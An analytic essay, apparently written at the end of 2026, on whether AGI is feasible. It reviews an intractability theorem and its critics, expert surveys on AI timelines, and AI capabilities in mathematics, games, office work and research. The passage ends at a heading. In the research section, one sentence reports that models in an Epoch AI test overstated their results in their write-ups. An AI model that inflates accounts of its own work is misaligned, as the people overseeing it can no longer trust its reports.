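In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI soon. They accept for the sake of argument that a mind could in principle run on a computer, but deny that this makes building one feasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions, with perfect data on human behaviour and every machine-learning method that anyone will ever invent.

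The engineer's problem, "AI-by-Learning", has a precise definition. The data are pairs (s, b), each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it, drawn from a distribution D. Each situation is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that:

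probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method only has to find such a program with a probability δ(n), which can be equally small.

This is a very low bar. Suppose each situation has n = 100 bits, and people might show two of the eight possible behaviours. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time. With a margin of 1/n, the AI passes if it does something human-like in 26% of situations. If δ(n) is also 1/n, the method passes if it finds such an AI in one attempt out of 100.

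The "Ingenia Theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n). The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve "Perfect-vs-Chance", a problem mathematicians already consider hard. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. The task is to determine whether some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or whether no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

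Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the pairs, as though each x were a situation and each y a person's behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program it returns on new pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one.
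4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists, because otherwise no program that short could do so. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no such program.

Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore let a computer solve all of those problems quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

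Van Rooij and colleagues therefore expect any attempt to scale up learning to situations of human complexity to use an astronomical amount of time and data. They call the AI systems that companies will produce in the next few decades "decoys", which look human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. They apply the argument to language, reasoning, problem-solving, analogy and perception separately, as well as to the whole mind. Building the parts one at a time would not help either. If each part were easy to learn, combining them would have to be intractable, because otherwise the whole would be easy to learn. If they are right, a collection of specialised services trained on human behaviour has no advantage over a single system.

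In the Dutch trade magazine Computable, van Rooij called it "impossible" to create AGI with human-level cognition. The theorem is weaker than that claim because it does not rule out a slow method succeeding, or a fast one succeeding in simple enough situations.

### Whether the theorem's assumption still holds

The proof produces a contradiction only if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for a computer that can make random choices. Nobody has proved this assumption, which is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference between solving and checking in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook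 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Fortnow, who believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. AI systems had by then settled several related questions. The complexity theorist Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve some NP-hard problems. Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, then raised it to 96%, the figure he gave that November in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson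 felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

The theorem's assumption has therefore not been disproved so far in 2026. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't fully establish it, because someone would still have to rule out fast methods that use random choices. But if P = NP, the theorem's conclusion would be false. That might not help engineers much, because a method that is fast in theory could still be too slow to use, as Basu and Sabin (2026) mention in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

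The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it weakens the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". A running time can grow faster than any fixed power of n and still be manageable at the sizes that matter. When n is 1,000, 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits, but 2 to the power of √n is only about 3.3 billion. Both growth rates are intractable by the formal definition. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) describes a similar objection to using complexity theory to study minds: the theory is mainly about how resource needs grow as problems get larger without limit, while brains and computers are finite.

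### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The main objection to the theorem concerns the distribution D, which the informal description treats as the way people behave. In the proof, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, D can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. Step 1 of the reduction depends on this, because it gives the learning method pairs of bits that have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on those pairs and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every possible distribution, which computer scientists have known in substance since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

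Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for training image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no fast method can learn to classify those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out a fast method for the trivial task of learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

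This kind of reasoning is mistaken because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in a particular case. Three-colouring, for example, is hard for some maps but not for all. Fortnow makes the same point about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

The best defence of the theorem would be that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so the data could include people following any procedure, even one that nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy isn't persuaded, because the procedure becomes much easier to learn if the data include the working on the paper. Without the working, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For instance, neither an AI nor another person could learn to predict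 messages that someone has encrypted with a secret, random key.

To repair the proof, someone would need to define the distribution of human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, even for a method whose built-in biases suit it. Guerzhoy's objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

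Existing language models are also evidence that human behaviour is not a worst case. Given the first thousand words of a newspaper article, a model predicts the next word far better than chance, and it generally does better with more of the article than with less. Writing is human behaviour, and a thousand words is not a trivially simple situation. Articles are a narrow sample of what people do, as van Rooij and colleagues could answer, but the theorem concerns performance only slightly better than guessing. If the theorem applied to human writing, models' predictions should drop towards chance as the text gets longer.

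Part of their case still holds. They are right that anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs a method that is sure to find it in a realistic time, and nobody has shown that they have one, as Guerzhoy agrees. Their theorem, like the no-free-lunch theorems, also rules out a guarantee based on general learning ability alone.

Some sceptics go further and hold that no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy (2026) replies that a physical process on Earth has already produced people who speak. If that problem was intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option isn't absurd, since our own existence is poor evidence of how likely it was, but accepting it is a large concession to make for the sake of the argument. The reply has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem concerns one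 way of building a mind, from samples of what people do, and evolution had no such samples.

An AI also does not have to be human-like to do human tasks. A Go program can win with a move no person would consider, even though that move does not reproduce human behaviour. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without using any records of human games.

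## What surveys of experts show about feasibility

Few people can judge arguments from Gödel's theorem or complexity theory, so many rely on what most experts believe. The usual claim is that experts agree human-level AI is feasible and disagree only about when it will arrive. To test that claim, a survey has to let respondents answer "never". Most surveys of AI researchers have instead asked for dates or probabilities, which are only indirect evidence of what the researchers think is possible.

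### Surveys that offered "never" as an answer

The poll with the largest share of sceptics took place at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the original summer workshop. Audience members voted on how soon machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", a phrase close to the wording of the 1955 conjecture. Of the 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 23 chose something sooner, according to counts Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers.

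This is weak evidence that experts thought such AI impossible. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that they may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. Answers to another question from the same day also suggest that the wording mattered. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, only 15 of 110 voters (14%) chose "never". If all 110 also voted on the question about simulating "every other aspect" of intelligence, at least 22 of them ruled that out but gave a date for understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought.

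An older poll is harder to interpret. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. The percentages Müller and Bostrom reproduce add up to only 62%, including 25% for "more than 50 years". The other 38% may have thought it would never happen, or may not have answered.

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, went to four groups:

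| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

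Respondents were asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and could tick "never" for each. Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Only those who ticked it for 10% came close to saying that HLMI is impossible. Someone who ticked it only for 90% might have thought that HLMI would probably exist by 2060, but that there was a 15% chance of something permanently preventing it.

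Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That fits badly with the survey's forecasts, in which only two people thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%. Some of the 30 may have meant that no single method would be enough.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This makes little difference to the dates for a 50% chance but more to those for a 90% chance, where the published median is 2075. If everyone who didn't tick "never" gave a year, that median comes from 142 dates. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median from the midpoint of those dates to about 60% of the way through them, so 2075 is too early as a summary of the whole group.

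### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of them about HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and 774 about FAOL (machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap between the two dates was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

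The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the answers comes from the questions and not from differences between the people. That gap is almost three times as long as the 24 years from 2023 to 2047. Such a large difference between answers to two similar questions suggests that respondents had no settled view of when machines could do all human work. Neither date should therefore be quoted alone as the opinion of the field.

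Even the same milestone gets different answers when the question runs the other way. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers, including these medians:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed time |
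|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

AI Impacts uses several wordings to reduce the influence of any one of them. It also estimates timelines indirectly by asking researchers how far their own area has come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL.

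Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pools the answers. The median pooled forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The experts disagree widely, since the middle half gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048. Pooling might stop people from quoting only the version they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those seven gave only the HLMI figure, which is the earlier date.

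Other surveys have similar gaps. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports predictions by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In one tournament, they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The AGI question required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or have a comparably profound effect.

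The published forecasts from the AI Impacts survey can't show how many respondents think HLMI or FAOL is impossible. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 15% within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that always rises towards 100%, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. A respondent who thought the chance would level off at 20%, because HLMI is probably impossible, is therefore counted as expecting it eventually.

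The raw answers contain hints of such people. The median answer for a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 years, so at least one respondent must have entered an enormous number, perhaps to mean "never". Adamczewski also found that opinion about FAOL by 2100 was extremely polarised, with one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Even for 2500, a significant minority were well short of certain that FAOL would have arrived.

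### Doubts about current methods

In 2025 a different survey seemed to show a consensus against feasibility. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The survey question, from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which is broader than language models.

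Someone could give that answer because they think AGI is impossible or because they think it needs a different method. There is some evidence in the report that many respondents had methods in mind. Of those who answered its questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit symbols and rules. In the chapter on robots and other AI with bodies, the panel saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance, but this was the panel's own view, not a survey result.

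Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that today's models are large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of steps. He said such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, which leaves gaps in what they learn. According to Live Science, experts saw more promise in probabilistic programming, in which a program represents uncertain knowledge explicitly.

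The 76% figure probably doesn't represent all 475 respondents either, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with bodies. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, reports that 36% answered its questions and warns that these people selected themselves. Live Science nevertheless reported a result from that chapter as the view of 79% of all respondents. If between 31% and 55% answered the question about scaling, 76% of them is roughly 110 to 200 people, rather than 361. About a fifth of the 475 were students.

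*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar result from a smaller survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 replied (10%). Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, but there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme.

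These doubts look considerably weaker at the end of 2026. Live Science mentioned that test scores had stopped rising and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. GPT-5 came out later in 2025, and the AI proofs of famous conjectures followed in 2026. The research organisation METR tracks the longest software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, after METR added a new Anthropic model.

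How far this counts against the 76% depends on what they meant by "current approaches". If they meant training ever larger language models, they could point out that some of the improvement came from reasoning models, which use more computation on each question. If they meant neural networks trained on large amounts of data, the progress since then is strong evidence that they underestimated the approach. It doesn't prove them wrong, because people still disagree about whether any system is AGI.

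### A panel's forecast for this century

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

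The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2100. The median forecasts of when it would happen, assuming it happens by then, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These years don't account for the 20% chance that it won't happen by 2100.

Combining the experts' medians gives a rough overall forecast. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The median date for a 75% chance, under the same assumption, was 2065, so the overall chance by then is 80% × 75%, or 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The forecast is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

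An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 leaves 20% for every other outcome. That 20% includes the chance that AGI is impossible, but also the chance that it arrives in 2110, that it costs ten times as much as people, that a company builds it but doesn't sell it, or that half the panel refuses to recognise it. To be consistent, the expert must put the chance that AGI is impossible at 20% or less, and may put it close to zero.

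Forecasts of what a panel will decide are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to an update posted below *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected the wording in its report. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for a probability.

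### Questions that take HLMI for granted

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that for some questions respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted.

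The question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. People could answer it without believing that, so their answers are no evidence of feasibility, and anyone who reports them should mention the assumption. The questions about timing didn't include it, but half the respondents had to give the number of years until HLMI was 90% likely, which makes sense only to people who think it will ever be that likely.

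Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in the same article that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. Her reply defends the subject of the survey but doesn't address the objection about assuming HLMI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the broader criticism that such questions invite guesswork. It argues that governments already bet on guesses about the future when deciding whether to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better to use than policymakers' unstated ones. AI Impacts also accepts that there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable.

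### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

People who think HLMI is impossible, or a confused idea, may be less likely to answer a survey about it. Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it biased and "a waste of time". To test for this problem, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't replied. Three then answered, and two of these expected HLMI earlier than was typical of their group. Three answers are too few to rule out the problem, and the test needed the opinions of the 25 who still didn't reply.

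AI Impacts took more precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts can't have made up most of the sample. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and expected HLMI sooner, which suggests a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. These are good reasons to trust the survey as a record of AI researchers' views, though 85% of those invited didn't respond.

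Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored the invitation. Mitchell told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people, who get less email, and criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

A bigger problem is that publishing about AI doesn't make someone an expert on whether a machine could do everything a mind can. That is also a question for neuroscience, philosophy and the theory of computation. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers and three came from biology or neuroscience. A survey of authors at AI conferences would mostly miss cognitive scientists such as van Rooij and her colleagues, who argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. Only 7.6% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had thought extensively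 about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

AI researchers also make large errors about their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI was solving such problems within three years. Their mistake was about timing and made AI look harder to build than it was, but it is also a reason not to give much weight to their intuitions about what machines will never do.

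### What the dates imply about feasibility

None of these surveys asked whether AI that can do every human cognitive task is possible in principle. We can still infer part of the answer, because nothing impossible ever happens. Anyone who gives an event a 60% chance of happening by some date must also think it is at least 60% likely to be possible:

chance that it is possible ≥ chance that it happens by a given date

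| Survey and question | Answer | Implied chance that it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: year by which HLMI is 90% likely | Up to 83.5% of respondents gave a year | At least 90%, for those respondents |
| Grace and colleagues: chance of HLMI within 40 years | Median of 50% | At least 50% |
| Grace and colleagues: chance of FAOL within 50 years | Median of 10% | At least 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: chance of AGI before 2100 | Median of 80% | At least 80% |

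The inference works only if respondents could give a low probability or answer "never". The table therefore leaves out the people whom AI Impacts asked how many years it would be until HLMI was 90% likely.

Most of the AI researchers and forecasters who responded to the surveys give a substantial chance to AI that can do a very wide range of human work, which implies that they think it may well be possible. The surveys don't establish that experts in general agree, because they reached few people from other relevant fields and many of those invited didn't reply.

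We can also only infer that experts agree about every cognitive task. Müller and Bostrom asked only about most professions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition lets a system fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. HLMI and FAOL cover everything, including physical work, so a respondent who gave FAOL a 10% chance may have had doubts about robot surgeons rather than about machines' cognitive abilities. A survey could avoid these problems by asking AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers and complexity theorists whether people can do any cognitive task that no machine ever could, and, if so, which one.

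## How much of human cognition AI covers at the end of 2026

In September 2026, two AI industry leaders said that the event those surveys ask about had already happened. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days after the release, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived". Huang wasn't a neutral judge, because OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Revell reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

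Within hours, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for doubting generative AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that people would surely find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed. Huxiu reports that about a week before Brockman's briefing, Sam Altman said the company had not quite reached AGI, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there.

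Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. That counts against calling it superintelligent. To judge whether it has reached the human level, we need to know what Goertzel can do that Astra can't.

In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that what is true of a part is true of the whole. It is a mistake to infer from a system's brilliant proof that it can run a shop, or from its failure to run a shop that it is bad at proofs. The evidence therefore has to be assessed separately for each kind of task.

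### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test, and many of the proposed ones had not been tried on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

One of the tests comes from a bet made in December 2024 between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

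| Who might manage it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate, engaging obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; convert any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check |

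On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months.

An AI that did all six of the tasks for ordinary adults and experts would still have to do two of the remaining four to win the bet, and very few people have ever done even one of those. Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Losing the bet would therefore be much weaker evidence that AI had not reached the level of an ordinary adult than a failure on the first four tasks would be.

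The bet also has an unusual rule for what counts as one system. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task using, say, $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The AGI Society is stricter and credits Astra only with what Astra itself has done.

### Mathematics

AI is furthest ahead of most people in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean certified it the next day, and a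 version of about 76,000 lines has since passed several independent checks.

Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work was divided similarly in a November result about putting the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy, and Astra led the detailed proof work.

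OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240.

AI therefore matches even the leading specialists at finding proofs. Choosing which problems are worth proving is a separate task, and VentureBeat notes that people still do it.

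### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the test in which an AI has to work out the goal without instructions, consists of small two-dimensional games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who together could solve every game. The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, so a player who wins with more actions than necessary scores lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

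Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because the model had access to more of its earlier work in one test than in the other. ARC Prize's standard software carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapter also keeps the model's reasoning, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect starting its analysis of each game again on every move, because the software then in use discarded its reasoning and, eventually, its oldest moves. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Other companies' models gain as well, and Strands Agents, which makes such software, reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95%.

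The Decoder explains that ARC Prize uses one standard setup to compare models fairly. It is the right choice for that purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the standard setup. On that setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

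The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. With it, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could win.

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that models from three companies had reached this level by mid-November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models.

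ARC Prize doesn't claim that any of this is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people have to learn.

### Computer and office work

Results are much more mixed on office work. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software and gives partial credit, and that it takes roughly 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, it scores 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

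These are the company's own figures, and The Next Web reported that it changed five of the numbers on its launch page after publication. Small gaps between models on that page therefore mean little, but a score that more than doubles is hard to explain as noise. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at banking support and scientific programming.

Whole projects are harder for AI systems than single tasks. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance jobs, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, to do from start to finish. The best system completed 2.5% of the jobs successfully in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, as Clark reports in *Import AI 464* (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the July result, and stronger models have come out since.

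The length of task an AI can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. According to Huxiu, Astra can handle tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. (METR's 80% figure for an Anthropic model in May was longer, so the two figures probably come from different tasks.) An employer who needs 99% would presumably have to give it even shorter tasks.

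Two of Huxiu's examples show how widely the results can vary. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to Astra, had it build a Library of Alexandria that visitors can walk through on a web page, with readable scrolls and rival accounts of the library's destruction. The project required programming, historical research, design and storytelling. By contrast, an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. It fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

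### Open-ended research

A mathematician usually knows what would count as a solution. In much of science, researchers also have to choose the question, decide which experiments would answer it and judge how good the answer is.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers graded their papers and rejected both. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team had recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain a result away, but two questions are a very small sample.

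The research group Epoch AI ran a more measurable test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

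AI does better at narrower parts of research. In one test that Clark describes, an agent has to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material using a simulator that may be wrong, and it can run only four more experiments of its own design. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Decoder reported that by June, people at Anthropic were making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. But that figure applied to incremental work between major changes of approach, and Anthropic stressed that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

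### Controlling a body

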